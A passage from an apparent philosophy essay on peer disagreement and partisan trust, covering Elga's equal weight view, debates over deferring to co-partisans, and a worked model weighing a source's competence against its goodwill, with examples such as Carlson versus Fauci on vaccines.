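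Elga accepts both halves of this. He writes that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related issues, her disagreement should make you more confident, and that in practice people will defer most to those whose views on related matters resemble their own. So his view justifies trusting one's own side more, even though it is called the equal weight view. This justification doesn't depend on loyalty or on assuming that opponents lie. Beth could be honest and reason carefully from a false moral premise, and still be wrong about most of what depends on it.

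However, Beth can do the same calculation with the same numbers, and she will be 89% confident that Ann is wrong. They can't both be right, and neither can tell from the calculation whether she is the one with the false premise.

Kelly notices the further difficulty that the result can depend on the order in which Ann learns things. Suppose she first finds out that she and Beth agree about many other moral questions, and reasonably comes to regard Beth as a peer. When they later disagree about souls, infants and rights, the ban on bootstrapping stops Ann from using those disagreements to lower her rating of Beth. In the invented example, she would have to drop to 50% confidence on each of the eight disputed questions, and would then expect both of them to score 5.6 out of ten. But if she had discovered the disagreements first, she could have rated Beth as a poor judge and kept her 80% confidence.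 Ann ends up with the same information either way, and it is hard to believe that the order should matter so much. Her low rating of Beth also depends on having held firm on the linked questions, and she still needs a reason for having done so.

### Whether silence supports confidence

Elga considers the objection that Ann shouldn't take her views on souls and rights for granted, because Beth disputes those too. According to this objection, Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one disagreement and ask whether Beth would be as likely as she is to get the cluster right. Ann could then no longer use Beth's other views as a reason to think Beth less reliable, and she would apparently have to suspend judgment after all.

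Elga replies that the question about the whole cluster has no answer. You can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez setting aside what you read in the tabloids, because they are a separate source of information. You can't set aside the fact that humans have bodies, because too much of what you believe about her depends on it. Elga thinks Ann's views on souls, infants and rights are more like the fact about bodies. Without them, she loses much of her moral and political outlook and has no definite opinion of Beth's judgment. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but her view of whether people who are good at mathematics are also good at ethics depends partly on her ethical outlook. So the equal weight view doesn't settle how Ann should respond to the larger dispute, and in particular it doesn't require her to suspend judgment.

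Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, raises two objections to this reply. First, he thinks that some intellectual virtues carry over from one subject to another. He takes some of his associates' religious views more seriously than others' because he knows that those associates are intelligent, thoughtful and well informed, and he can know this without agreeing with them about religion. Second, he argues that even if Ann has no definite opinion of Beth, she isn't entitled to assume that Beth is the worse judge. Someone with no good grounds for believing either a claim or its opposite should withhold judgment, and this applies to the claim that Ann is a better judge than Beth. Simpson thinks that if Ann doesn't know which of them is the better judge, she should move towards the middle.

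Simpson thinks it would be a real loss if people had to abandon most of their convictions about politics and religion, since those convictions are part of who they are and passionate argument does a society some good. But he sees no way to avoid this conclusion by denying that opponents are peers.

Christensen disagrees with Simpson about where the burden of proof lies. He holds that you should lower your confidence only when you have strong reasons, independent of the dispute, to think that your opponents are well informed and likely to reason correctly. Having no reason to think badly of them is not enough. He warns that the opposite rule leads to scepticism, since there is always some possible opponent whose standards differ so much from yours that you share no basis for rating them. If Christensen is right, Ann may keep the confidence her own reasons gave her when she has no independent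 basis for assessing Beth.

Christensen's rule seems better for disagreements as deep as the one Elga has in mind, but it supports Ann less than Elga's example first appeared to. If setting aside the whole cluster leaves her with no definite opinion of Beth, it also leaves her with no definite opinion of Carol, whom she rated well for agreeing with her about the same questions. She can't count Carol's support as extra evidence, and she can't treat Beth's disagreement as a reason to raise her confidence to 89%. Having no definite opinion of Beth lets Ann keep her original confidence, but it gives her no reason to weigh her friends' opinions above Beth's.

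The reply also covers fewer cases than partisans might hope. Ann and Beth disagree about moral foundations, where it is hard to say who is a good judge without taking sides. Elga says a hotly contested factual claim would work just as well as an example. But people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder, or whether a vaccine is safe, usually agree that training, access to data and a record of successful predictions make someone a better judge. These reasons don't depend on the dispute, so Ann would have a definite opinion of Beth's judgment on such questions and would have to act on it.

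### When the disagreement is between groups

Most of these examples involve two people, but partisans disagree as groups. Christensen argues that this usually strengthens the case for giving ground. Suppose you are certain that your favourite restaurant is on one street, and a friend who knows the city equally well is certain that it is on another. You can reasonably suspect that something has gone wrong with your friend, because you know that you aren't drunk, exhausted or joking, and you can't be as sure about her. You can't explain away a dispute with ten professors on each side like this. You can vouch for yourself but not for your nine allies, and it would be silly to suppose that all ten opponents were drunk or joking when they made up their minds.

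Philosophers who agree on one question often disagree on the next, which makes it hard for any of them to believe they belong to an especially gifted group. Political views tend to cluster by party, so partisans disagree with their allies less often and can more easily believe that their group is especially gifted.

Christensen does not think that every public controversy calls for doubt. Humans evolved from earlier life forms, and he sees no need to become less sure of it just because many Americans disagree. He first considers pointing out that nearly all the relevant scientists accept evolution. But some of those who deny it hold that certain ancient texts outrank science, so they don't accept that these scientists are experts on the question, and he can't treat the scientists' agreement as evidence that both sides accept. He also has no reason, independent of the dispute, to think that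 their method of reading texts leads to the truth about biology, so his rule doesn't require him to become less confident. Putting the burden of proof where Simpson puts it would have very odd results in a case like this.

Economic questions are different because both sides agree that evidence should settle them. Christensen considers whether a higher minimum wage would benefit poor Americans. Most citizens know too little economics for their opinions to count for much. This includes the two readers with their two articles, whose confidence should probably be closer to 0.5 regardless of their disagreement. Politicians may have good advisers, but they say what pleases voters and donors, so their public disagreement is poor evidence of what they think. Senior academic economists can mostly say what they like. Christensen thinks that if these economists turn out to be evenly divided, a liberal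 who favours a higher minimum wage should become less confident, and perhaps put less money and effort into campaigning for it.

She might resist by finding reasons to discount the economists who disagree with her. Economists are fairly well off, she might say, and well-off people gain from an unconstrained labour market, so self-interest will push some of them towards conservative conclusions. A conservative could reply that universities are full of liberals who tend to hire people like themselves, so group loyalty will push academic economists the other way. At first sight, neither argument depends on any view about the minimum wage, and both point to a possible bias. Christensen thinks such arguments are legitimate more often in politics than in philosophy, because the higher stakes make bias more likely.

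But he also thinks that people will overrate their independent reasons for discrediting an opponent. We tend to interpret evidence to support what we already believe, and discrediting an opponent is an indirect way of doing that. It is also hard to judge how strong these reasons are in the middle of the dispute they must be independent of. He advises being more generous to opponents than seems necessary, especially on questions you care about. One test is whether you would accept the same argument about bias if it discredited your own side. A liberal who dismisses conservative economists because they are rich should be equally ready to dismiss rich economists who agree with her.

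### Opponents who are almost equals

Matheson, in *Disagreement*, points out that nobody ever meets an exact peer, which he defines as someone with equally good faculties, equally good evidence and equal intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness. A perfectly balanced dispute also requires both people to have good reason to think that they are peers and that they really disagree. Each must be as sure of what the other believes as of what they believe themselves. Neither can have been drunk, tired or otherwise at a disadvantage at the time, and both must be reliable on the topic, because splitting the difference between two unreliable judges achieves nothing.

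Departures from this ideal don't by themselves allow partisans to ignore the other person. Matheson imagines two reliable thermometers in the same room, one slightly more reliable than the other. The better one reads 80 degrees and the other reads 74. You should trust the better thermometer more, but you should be less confident that it is 80 degrees than you were before you looked at the other one. Likewise, if you have a small advantage over your opponent, you can adjust your view less, but you still have to adjust it.

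Some advantages make no difference. A physicist is no more likely than a ten-year-old to know where the nearest coffee shop is, so a partisan who is proud of her degree should ask whether it is relevant to the question. Having better evidence can make a very large difference. If your opponent relies on a single study and you know that its authors have withdrawn it, you may be able to give his opinion no weight. You also usually know your own mind better than his, and the chance that he is exaggerating or doesn't mean what he says is a small reason to change your view less.

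All of this can count against you as well. Your opponent may have read more than you have, or you may be the one whose job or family is at stake. Matheson thinks there is no general rule for how such reasons add up, and compares this to W. D. Ross's ethics, in which a person has several duties and has to work out in each case which is the most pressing. This gives less guidance than one would like, but it does rule out the common habit of listing only an opponent's disadvantages, since the answer depends on the balance between his and your own.

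### Where Elga still requires people to move

Elga's view requires partisans to give their opponents more weight than the story of Ann and Beth suggests. The story depends on a disagreement so deep that the two share no ground from which to rate each other's judgment. If they agreed about most of politics and ethics and differed only on abortion and a few closely related questions, Ann would have a definite and probably high opinion of Beth's judgment. Beth might then be a peer or nearly one, and Ann would have to give her view a good deal of weight. Likewise, if an opponent differs from you only a little on matters related to an unfamiliar question, you may expect her to be almost as likely as you to answer it correctly. If so, her disagreement should make you much less confident in your answer.

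Elga's argument applies most strongly to allies. If someone who shares your political framework considers a new question and reaches the opposite conclusion, you can't attribute the disagreement to her framework, and you will often have to regard the question as open. A partisan who uses the argument to discount opponents must therefore also take dissent within her own party seriously, rather than call the dissenter a traitor and remain just as confident.

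Simpson thinks this is backwards, because small disagreements with like-minded friends change our minds while profound ones with people who see the world differently do not. He calls it a selective and self-serving dogmatism. Elga's defence is that his view concerns only the bare fact of disagreement, and that everyone should still listen to opponents' arguments with an open mind. That defence helps only if people do listen, and someone who already considers an opponent less reliable than a coin toss is unlikely to give her arguments much time.

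Elga thinks that only a small portion of disagreements about hotly disputed matters are between people who share enough common ground to count as peers or near-peers, though he also says that his view requires far more deference than most people show. The size of that portion depends partly on how people draw the boundaries of a dispute. Two neighbours who vote for different parties may disagree about abortion and guns but agree about what makes a good doctor, how to read a drug trial and which local official is corrupt. If one of them asks whether the other is a good judge of a vaccine, the relevant topics are the ones they agree on.

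## Trusting people who share one's values

Ann rated Carol's judgment above Beth's because she had discussed ten linked questions with each of them. Voters seldom know that much about the people who address them. Often they know only the speaker's party, and they need some reason to think that the party label can stand in for all those conversations. Rini offers one, in an argument with three steps:

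1. A person's party reflects their values.
2. People who share my values tend, by my lights, to get questions of value right.
3. So a co-partisan's testimony on a question of value deserves more weight from me than a stranger's or an opponent's.

Questions of value are about what is good, fair or worth pursuing, rather than matters of fact. The second step is less conceited than it looks, because anyone who thinks cruelty to animals is wrong has to think that people who agree with her are right about that. The step adds only that people who got the earlier questions right will probably get the next one right too. A voter reasons the same way about a paediatrician with a good record.

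Woodard sees two problems with deferring to others on political questions, even if citizens have to do so on most of them. Telling good advisers from bad ones takes a good deal of knowledge. And when a question is partly about values, deferring seems to mean treating someone else as a higher authority on right and wrong, which many philosophers find objectionable. Deferring to an ally who shares your values appears to solve both problems. Allies are easy to find because politicians and many neighbours announce their party. You also don't have to treat an ally as a moral authority, because you supply the values and use the ally like a calculator to work out what those values imply.

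Woodard illustrates this with Senator Bernie Sanders. Suppose he says that there should be a $15 minimum wage, and a supporter believes it because he said so. If she thinks he has deeper insight into right and wrong than she does, she is deferring to his moral judgment. If she thinks he shares her values and has simply spent longer on the question, she is only relying on the thinking he has done. Now suppose he says instead that a $15 minimum wage would reduce poverty without affecting unemployment, and she believes him and concludes for herself that the minimum should be $15. Woodard does not count this as deferring about values. But Rini's three steps help the supporter least in this case, because they give her a reason to trust Sanders about what is fair, and his claim is about unemployment.

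### Right by whose lights

The argument depends on the phrase "by my lights". Worsnip, in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources* (2019), objects that nobody becomes trustworthy just because I judge them to be. A racist may be convinced that black people constantly lie, which makes them unreliable by his lights, but hardly anyone would say that this makes it reasonable for him to dismiss what they tell him. The same principle would also settle every disagreement between equals much too quickly, since by my lights the other person is always the one who is wrong.

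A defender of Rini can reply that you have to use some values to judge whether anyone is good at questions of value. Two friends who split a restaurant bill can check their answers on a calculator, but they have no similar way to check what is fair. Elga made much the same point about Ann's opinion of Beth. The racist's belief, however, is a factual claim about how often certain people tell the truth, and evidence could show that it is false. So his case is a good reason not to rate people's honesty or factual knowledge by your own unsupported opinions, but a weaker reason not to rate their moral judgment by your own values.

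Worsnip's objection still limits the argument. An ally's testimony on a question of value is no better supported than the values that made you trust the ally. Members of a group with vile values could follow the three steps correctly and become more confident every time they consulted one another.

### Which facts matter and which facts are true

News reports are mostly about facts, so Rini needs a further argument to cover them. She points out that anyone who passes on a political story has judged that it matters. If a friend shares an article about a restaurant that closed after a wage rise, she is telling you that you ought to care about restaurants closing. An ally's judgment about what matters is more likely to match yours, so Rini would extend the extra trust to factual claims that bear on politics.

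Worsnip agrees that choosing stories involves values. An editor who has to choose between an accident that killed two people nearby and a bomb that killed a hundred in a distant country can't decide from the facts alone. But a friend who is good at judging which claims would matter if they were true may be bad at judging whether they are true, for example whether the restaurant closed because of the wage rise.

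Van Doorn uses Rini's idea to explain how people who care about accuracy can come to believe dubious stories. On this account, when an ally insists that a story is important, you may set aside your doubts about it. That may well happen, but setting them aside is a mistake. You have more reason to check an important story, because a false belief about something important does more damage.

Rini's point might still justify *listening* to your own side more, even if it doesn't justify believing them more. Nobody has time to read everything, so it makes sense to choose outlets that cover what you care about. Worsnip replies that an outlet's values can also lead it to leave out stories that are awkward for its cause. He imagines a talk show host who opposes government regulation. The host accepts that humans are warming the planet but never mentions the evidence, because his listeners might then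 change their minds about regulation. A listener who shares his values and hears nobody else will miss a fact that she would have thought highly relevant. So it is reasonable to listen to such a programme, but unwise to rely on it alone.

Levy defends Rini differently. As Millar reports, Levy holds that many questions that look purely factual are "normatively inflected", meaning that people's values affect how they answer them. A conservative could reasonably suspect that politics distorts a liberal's assessment of the evidence on climate change, and could rate the liberal as less competent on that subject. Millar agrees with Levy on this, but thinks it doesn't make a like-minded television pundit a better judge of vaccines than a medical scientist.

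Another problem with Levy's answer is that politics can bias an ally's judgment too. Worsnip describes two opponents of regulation. Jayla opposes it because she thinks it has bad results, and Bobby opposes it because he thinks it violates people's liberty whatever the results. Man-made climate change is evidence against Jayla's view, and it forces Bobby to choose between liberty and an environmental disaster. Both are therefore tempted to deny it, although Bobby's belief in liberty has no bearing on what is happening to the climate. Anyone who shares Bobby's values is likely to share his temptation. When Bobby tells such a person that the climate is fine, their shared values are a reason to discount what he says.

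So Levy's point supports giving less weight to what people say when they welcome the conclusion they are reporting, whichever side they are on. Some voters seem to do this. Lepoutre's *Democratic group cognition* (2020) cites the political scientist Adam Berinsky's finding that both Republicans and Democrats were more willing to believe a claim that helped a Democratic policy when a Republican made it.

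### How much evidence is enough

Lepoutre has a better argument that values matter to factual testimony. Evidence hardly ever proves a scientific claim, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough before asserting it. That decision depends partly on how bad it would be to assert a false claim or fail to assert a true one, which is a question of value.

Suppose an economist is deciding whether to warn the public that a higher minimum wage will eliminate many jobs. If she gives a false warning, low-paid workers may lose a pay rise for nothing. If she keeps quiet and the danger is real, people may lose their jobs. An economist who considers wrongly keeping quiet four times as bad as giving a false warning will do less expected harm by speaking up as soon as the danger is more than 20% likely. One who considers a false warning four times as bad should wait until the danger is more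 than 80% likely. Both are honest, and they may agree completely about the evidence, but a listener who doesn't know their values can't tell whether a warning means the danger is more than 20% likely or more than 80% likely.

Lepoutre gives the example of a woman from a rural area with few jobs, where environmental rules threaten the main employers. She has some reason to suspect that a climate scientist who has never thought about such places will announce conclusions on too little evidence.

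Lepoutre doesn't think this reason is usually strong enough to justify rejecting climate science. The scientist's values would have to make a real difference to the standard of evidence and differ substantially from the listener's, and the listener's own values must not be badly wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, doesn't meet the first condition. Following the philosopher Stephen John, Lepoutre notes that the panel leaves out relatively untested science and research that has not passed peer review, so its standard is very high whatever its members' politics. Listeners who require 20% or 80% certainty should both believe a body that speaks only when it is 95% sure. Values matter more when an expert speaks on middling evidence, as an economist may have to do when forecasting the effects of a new law.

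### What members of a group know from experience

The arguments so far give people little reason to believe those who share their values about plain matters of fact. Lepoutre thinks shared group membership can provide such a reason, because people in the same position learn the same things. He takes this idea from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that members of a social group face similar obstacles and advantages. Women are harassed at work more often than men, so they are more likely to know how common it is and to treat it as a serious problem. A middle-class black man knows from experience that shop staff follow him around, which a middle-class white man may never have noticed.

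One objection is that people don't choose most of these groups, so belonging to one seems a poor basis for political judgment. Lepoutre replies that how you came to be in a position doesn't affect what you can see from it. He also cites evidence that shared membership has practical effects. Women legislators have usually been the ones to put sexual harassment on the agenda, and the political scientist Nicholas Carnes found that legislators from working-class backgrounds were more likely to support policies, such as social security, that respond to working-class concerns. Voters can therefore do well to elect people like themselves, but this evidence doesn't show whether those legislators knew more than their colleagues or just cared more.

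Experience is also a better guide to problems than to solutions. People in a town that has lost its main employer know that the jobs are gone. To judge which policy would bring them back, they would need to know what each policy costs and how firms would respond to it, which they don't learn from living there.

An example that van Doorn discusses shows how easily people overlook this difference. The political scientist Katherine Cramer found that some rural residents believed their areas received less public money per person than cities did. In fact the amounts were roughly the same. Van Doorn argues that the false belief still captured something real, because broadband and schools cost more per person where few people live, so the same money buys less. That is a fair defence, but the residents had first-hand knowledge only of the services, not of the budget, so their neighbours had reason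 to give extra trust to their complaints about broadband but not to their claims about the money.

Lepoutre accepts that a group's experience can leave its members unaware of some problems as well as teach them about others. A middle-class couple struggling to pay for their children's college know a lot about that problem but may underestimate how much harder life is for poorer families. He thinks such blind spots are worst in privileged groups, who don't see the most serious problems, but that every group has some.

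These groups are also distinct from political parties. Lepoutre connects the two by arguing that if most people like you support a party, you have some reason to think it understands your situation. But the connection is fairly loose. A waitress who votes Democratic can learn more about living on the minimum wage from a Republican waitress than from most Democratic senators.

### Whether people get their values from their party

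The first step in Rini's argument is that a person's party reflects their values. Woodard argues that for most people the influence runs mainly the other way, and they adopt the values of a party they are already attached to. Some of her evidence comes from the political scientist Paul Goren, who found in 2005 that people's party identity influenced their support for limited government and equal opportunity, but that their support for these values did not influence their party identity. In a later study, Goren and colleagues found that Republicans who learned that Democrats support equality of opportunity reduced their own support for it by more than Democrats increased theirs.

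Woodard also cites Matthew Levendusky's research on what people do when their position on an issue no longer matches their party's. In 53% of cases they changed their position to fit the party, and in 28% they changed party to fit their position. This evidence is indirect, because a position on an issue is not a value. Woodard infers that people who keep adjusting their positions will come under pressure to adjust their values as well.

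If she is right, agreement between co-partisans is much weaker evidence for their values than it seems. Suppose two Democrats think that reducing inequality matters more than economic growth, and both picked this up from the party. If the party had taught them the reverse, they would have agreed about that instead. Their agreement is about as likely if the value is mistaken as if it is correct, so it shouldn't make either of them more confident.

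Woodard considers the reply that everybody's values have to come from somewhere. She answers that broad human values, such as openness to change, don't need to come from politics and may be partly innate, and that there is little evidence that they line up with party. She sees no reason to prefer values that come from a party over values that come from, say, a religion. She accepts that some voters chose their party because they already agreed with it, but they are a small part of the electorate and the best informed, so they have the least need to defer to anyone.

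Woodard thinks this evidence shows that partisans defer out of loyalty. Van Doorn replies that party membership is linked to class, race and region, and that people often explain their political views by referring to the interests of such groups. A voter who changes her position to match her party's may therefore be trusting better-informed people to know which policies would help people like her. For example, a Democrat might support a $15 minimum wage because she wants to help the low-paid, then change her mind when her party's leaders turn against it, saying that it would eliminate too many jobs. She would count among Levendusky's 53%, although her values have stayed the same and she may only have concluded that she had the economics wrong.

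He supports this with experiments in which partisans did not simply follow their leaders. Ben Tappin and colleagues showed Trump-voting Republicans and Biden-voting Democrats persuasive messages about a policy. The messages moved them by about the same amount even when they learned that their party's leader (Trump or Biden) took the opposite view. Anthony Fowler and William Howell told people what leaders of both parties thought about various issues, and found that partisans sometimes moved towards the position of the other party's leader, which blind loyalty can't easily explain.

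Van Doorn's reply explains Levendusky's figures as well as Woodard's account does, but it doesn't deal with Goren's findings, which are about the values themselves. Someone can listen to arguments about the best way to reduce poverty and still have learned from her party how much poverty matters. The experiments show that partisans respond to more than loyalty, but not where their values came from.

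How much Woodard's objection matters depends on what you want from an ally. If you want help working out what your values imply, it doesn't matter where either of you got them. Two people who learned to hate inequality from the same party can still use each other's reasoning. But if you want the ally's agreement to reassure you that your values are *right*, the origin of those values matters a great deal, and Woodard's evidence suggests that you should take little reassurance from it. Even relying on allies only to work out implications carries a risk. Someone whose values move whenever the party's do will always find that her allies agree with her, and she won't notice if the party has led her away from something she used to care about, which could let party leaders create the opinions they claim to be obeying.

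### Taking the minimum wage apart

Whether the government should raise the minimum wage to $15 involves several questions, and an ally's testimony deserves extra weight on only some of them.

| Question | Kind | Whose word deserves extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| How many jobs would the rise cost, and how far would it reduce poverty? | Fact | People who have studied employment and pay, from either party |
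| How do workers manage when an employer cuts their hours? | Fact | People who have done such work, from either party |
| How many lost jobs would be an acceptable price for higher pay? | Value | People who share the hearer's values |
| Do low-paid workers earn less than they deserve? | Mixture | Allies on what people deserve, and well-informed people on what they earn |
| Is the evidence good enough to act on? | Mixture | Experts on how strong it is, and allies on how bad each mistake would be |
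| Should the government raise the minimum to $15? | Mixture | Allies who also know the economics |

The last row covers most of what voters hear, since politicians and commentators tend to offer verdicts. An example with invented numbers shows how much shared values can add in this case. Suppose a voter thinks a rise is worthwhile if fewer than 5 of every 100 affected workers would lose their jobs. She treats every figure from 0 to 10 as equally likely, so she is 50% confident that the rise is worthwhile. Two economists know the true figure. One shares her limit of 5, and the other would accept a rise only if the figure were below 1.

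Either answer from the economist who shares her limit settles the question for her. If the other economist says no, she learns only that the figure is above 1. Most of the figures she would accept are still possible, so her confidence should fall only from 50% to about 44%. On a question like this one, she can reasonably give her ally's "no" far more weight, even though both economists are honest and know the same facts.

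Her opponent's "yes," however, means that the figure is below 1, well within her limit, so it should convince her as completely as her ally's would.

Belonging to the same party also doesn't make someone an ally in the sense that counts here. Woodard notes that people with the same values may weigh them differently. A fellow party member who cares about both pay and jobs might set her limit on lost jobs at 8. She would say yes if the figure were 7, so her "yes" should raise the voter's confidence only to about 63%. The voter would do well to find out how many lost jobs a co-partisan would accept before relying on that person's verdict.

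She can also avoid the problem by asking for the figure and applying her own limit to it. The economist's values then don't matter, provided he answers honestly. If the economist with the limit of 1 tells her that the rise would eliminate 3 jobs in every 100, she should support it on his word, even though he opposes it. But he may foresee this, so she has to consider whether he would still tell her the truth.

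## Weighing loyalty against expertise

An economist who opposes a higher minimum wage could turn a voter against it by exaggerating, telling her that it would eliminate 8 jobs in every 100 rather than 3. Her political ally may know much less about employment but has less reason to deceive her. To choose between them, she has to decide how much expertise she would give up for a source who is more likely to be honest.

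### Why people look for goodwill

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that the main danger in learning from other people is deception. Others are mistaken no more often than we are, and they know things we don't, so if everyone were honest we would do well to believe them almost blindly. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and sometimes they do best by misleading us. People are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training and even when the liar is three years old, so it makes more sense to ask what the speaker stands to gain. In one of their examples, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

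The psychologist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has applied this reasoning to groups. According to Millar, Mercier thinks that members of the same coalition share more interests than people picked at random, so they should be more benevolent towards one another. If a speaker belongs to your group, that is some evidence that she won't mislead you.

Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, uses this idea to defend people who reject climate science. Hearers check a source's competence to protect themselves against fools, and its benevolence to protect themselves against exploitation. According to Levy, conservatives can see that climate scientists are competent, but the scientists fail the test of benevolence, so conservatives believe politicians and a few dissenting researchers instead. Liberals apply the same two tests and believe the scientists. On this account, liberals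 have much better-founded beliefs about the climate, but they are luckier than conservatives, not more rational. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), Levy again calls it rational to favour your own side, because people who don't share your values may try to exploit you, but he accepts that on climate change this way of forming beliefs has gone "spectacularly wrong" for very many people.

Van Doorn's *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* adds that the danger of being misled by an opponent grows as a topic becomes more politicised. An opponent gains nothing by lying about the way to the station but may gain a good deal by lying about immigration. So a hearer who cares only about accuracy should be most wary of opponents on the most politicised questions, where people's favouritism towards their own side looks most tribal.

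But a party also has a motive to mislead its own supporters, because it wants their votes and money and can get more of both by alarming them. Allies gain more from exaggerating when a topic is more contested, so van Doorn's argument gives the voter a reason to be more careful with everyone. Van Doorn notes Worsnip's point that people on your own side can exploit you too, and he bases most of his defence of partisan trust on competence instead.

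### Carlson and Fauci

Millar agrees that people should consider both competence and benevolence, but thinks that those who believe partisan misinformation weigh the two badly. His main example is a conservative who believed the television host Tucker Carlson when he questioned the safety of the COVID-19 vaccines, and disbelieved Anthony Fauci, the immunologist who advised the American government during the pandemic. The vaccines are safe and effective, but this viewer couldn't test that for himself.

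Millar lets the viewer think that Fauci is biased against Republicans, and that Carlson has good judgment and can get advice from experts. The viewer still knows that Fauci has the training to evaluate a vaccine and that Carlson doesn't. To rate Carlson as more competent, the viewer would need some reason to think that Carlson can tell when mainstream scientists have gone wrong and which of their critics are right, which requires scientific training. Millar concludes that the viewer should believe a highly competent scientist with no goodwill towards him over a wholly benevolent pundit, because the scientist is less likely to mislead him than the pundit is to be mistaken.

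The viewer might reply that the scientists seem incompetent to him. Millar answers that people usually get this opinion from politicians and pundits, who are no better at judging scientists than at judging vaccines. But almost every medicine people take and product they use gives them evidence that scientists understand their own fields. Another viewer might rely on one of the few scientists who reject the mainstream view. Millar thinks this seldom helps, because people tend to choose such scientists on a pundit's recommendation, or because the scientists agree with what pundits have already said.

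### How much competence goodwill can replace

Millar says only that it is "plausible" that the gap in competence matters more than the gap in benevolence. A simple model can show when he is right. Suppose that a source knows the truth with probability *c* and otherwise guesses, so that its honest opinion is right with probability *p* = (1 + *c*)/2. It reports that opinion honestly with probability *b*, and otherwise says whatever suits its side. If a report suits the source's side, its likelihood ratio is

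(1 − *b*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (1 − *bp*)

In a hypothetical case, a friendly pundit with *c* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9 asserts that a new vaccine is dangerous, a claim that suits the hearer's party. His honest opinion is right 65% of the time, so he will assert this with probability 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.685 if it is true and 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.415 if it is false, a ratio of 1.65 in favor of the claim. An opposing expert with *c* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6 denies the claim, which suits her side. She will deny it with probability 0.97 if it is false and 0.43 if it is true, a ratio of 2.26 against the claim. A hearer who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.5 should lower it to 0.42 after listening to both.

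That estimate of the expert's honesty is harsh, since it means that four times in ten she ignores what she believes and gives her party's answer. She still outweighs the pundit, and would unless *b* fell below about 0.43. Even if the pundit were perfectly honest, his ratio would rise only to 1.86, which the expert would match with a *b* of 0.5. So Millar is right about a scientist who is honest more than half the time, whatever she feels about the hearer, but wrong about one who always gives her party's answer, because her denial has a ratio of 1 and even a poorly informed friend has a higher ratio than that.

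The table uses other invented values to show what else the answer depends on. In each row, an ally asserts the claim, an opponent denies it, and the hearer starts with a credence of 0.5.

| Case | Ally (*c*, *b*) | Opponent (*c*, *b*) | Ally's ratio | Opponent's ratio | Credence after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pundit against expert | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 0.42 |
| The expert becomes more partisan | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.65 | 1.38 | 0.55 |
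| The pundit and the expert both become more partisan | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 0.48 |
| Both are equally competent | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6 | 2.93 | 1.69 | 0.63 |

Van Doorn's argument about politicised topics works if a bitter dispute makes opponents less honest but doesn't affect allies' honesty. If it makes both less honest by the same amount, the hearer should lean slightly towards the expert's view. When the two sources are equally competent, the hearer should clearly favour the ally, as Millar accepts.

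Goodwill can also make up for a substantial lack of knowledge. An ally with a *b* of 0.9 would need a *c* of only about 0.47 to match the opposing expert, whose *c* is 0.9. A Republican who distrusts federal officials can therefore ask a local doctor who votes as she does, instead of having to choose between those officials and a television host such as Carlson. The doctor may know less about vaccines than an epidemiologist but knows far more than Carlson.

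### Treating the statement itself as a sign of hostility

The disagreement between Levy and Millar depends largely on how low a value of *b* a conservative can reasonably give a scientist. Levy argues that it can be very low, because views about climate change have become markers of party membership. On Levy's account, a scientist who says that humans are warming the planet signals that she belongs with the left and therefore lacks goodwill towards conservatives.

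This is partly right, but it is easy to count the signal twice. Suppose a hearer thinks that an opposing expert with a *c* of 0.9 is equally likely to be wholly honest or a loyalist who always gives the party's answer. Before she speaks, that amounts to a *b* of 0.5, and her denial of the claim has a ratio of 1.86. If the hearer began at 0.5 on the claim, her denial should also raise his credence that she is a loyalist from one half to two thirds, since a loyalist was certain to deny it and an honest expert was not. He can use that higher figure when she speaks about something else. But if he uses it to recalculate the weight of the same denial, he will get a ratio of only 1.44, which is too low because the 1.86 already allowed for the chance that she was a loyalist.

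A hearer who goes further and treats the denial as proof of bad faith will give it no weight. He will then believe experts only when they agree with his party, so he can't learn from any of them that his party is wrong. Levy's account explains how someone could get into this position without being stupid or careless, but it doesn't make the position reasonable.

### Whether opponents would deceive their own side

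Millar has another reason for thinking that the viewer's value of *b* for Fauci is too low. Fauci's statements about COVID-19 were public, so Democrats also heard them. If the viewer thinks that Fauci dislikes Republicans because he is loyal to Democrats, the viewer should also think that Fauci would not want to mislead Democrats about a dangerous disease. Opponents can deceive you without also misleading their own side only when they can tailor a message to you or to people like you.

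A voter should give more weight to what an opponent tells a mixed audience, or his own supporters, than to a leaflet he sends only to her side. She may also be less protected among allies than she feels. A host whose audience is almost entirely conservative can tailor his message to conservatives, and if he misleads them, few people in the audience are likely to object.

Millar considers the objection that Fauci might willingly mislead Democrats too if it helped their common cause. He answers that the viewer must then suspect Carlson of misleading conservatives for their cause, since the viewer has no good evidence that only liberals behave this way. This is a good answer to someone who wants to go on trusting Carlson. It lowers *b* on both sides, as in the third row of the table, so the choice depends on competence. But it is inconsistent with the claim that public statements are safe, because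 speakers on both sides might deceive everyone.

Some people probably mislead their own side in the belief that they are helping it. *Epistemic Trust and Liberal Justification* (Fuerstein, 2012) describes "epistemic alienation", in which members of a group come to believe that another group is distorting the evidence in ways that harm them, so they publicly distort it themselves to protect what they value. One of its examples is the response to President Obama's health care plan. In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president the year before, popularised the false claim that the plan would create "death panels" of officials to decide which older people deserved care. Fuerstein allows that ignorance and political strategy also played a part in such cases, and some of those who repeated the claim no doubt believed it. But Republicans heard it too, and a speaker who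 knew it was false could still have thought he was helping them if he was sure the plan would hurt them.

In a milder example, Fauci told the *New York Times* in December 2020 that he had been raising his public estimates of how many people would have to be immune for the epidemic to die out. He did so partly because of new research and partly because he thought the country was ready to hear a higher figure. He had given Democrats the same lower figures as everyone else.

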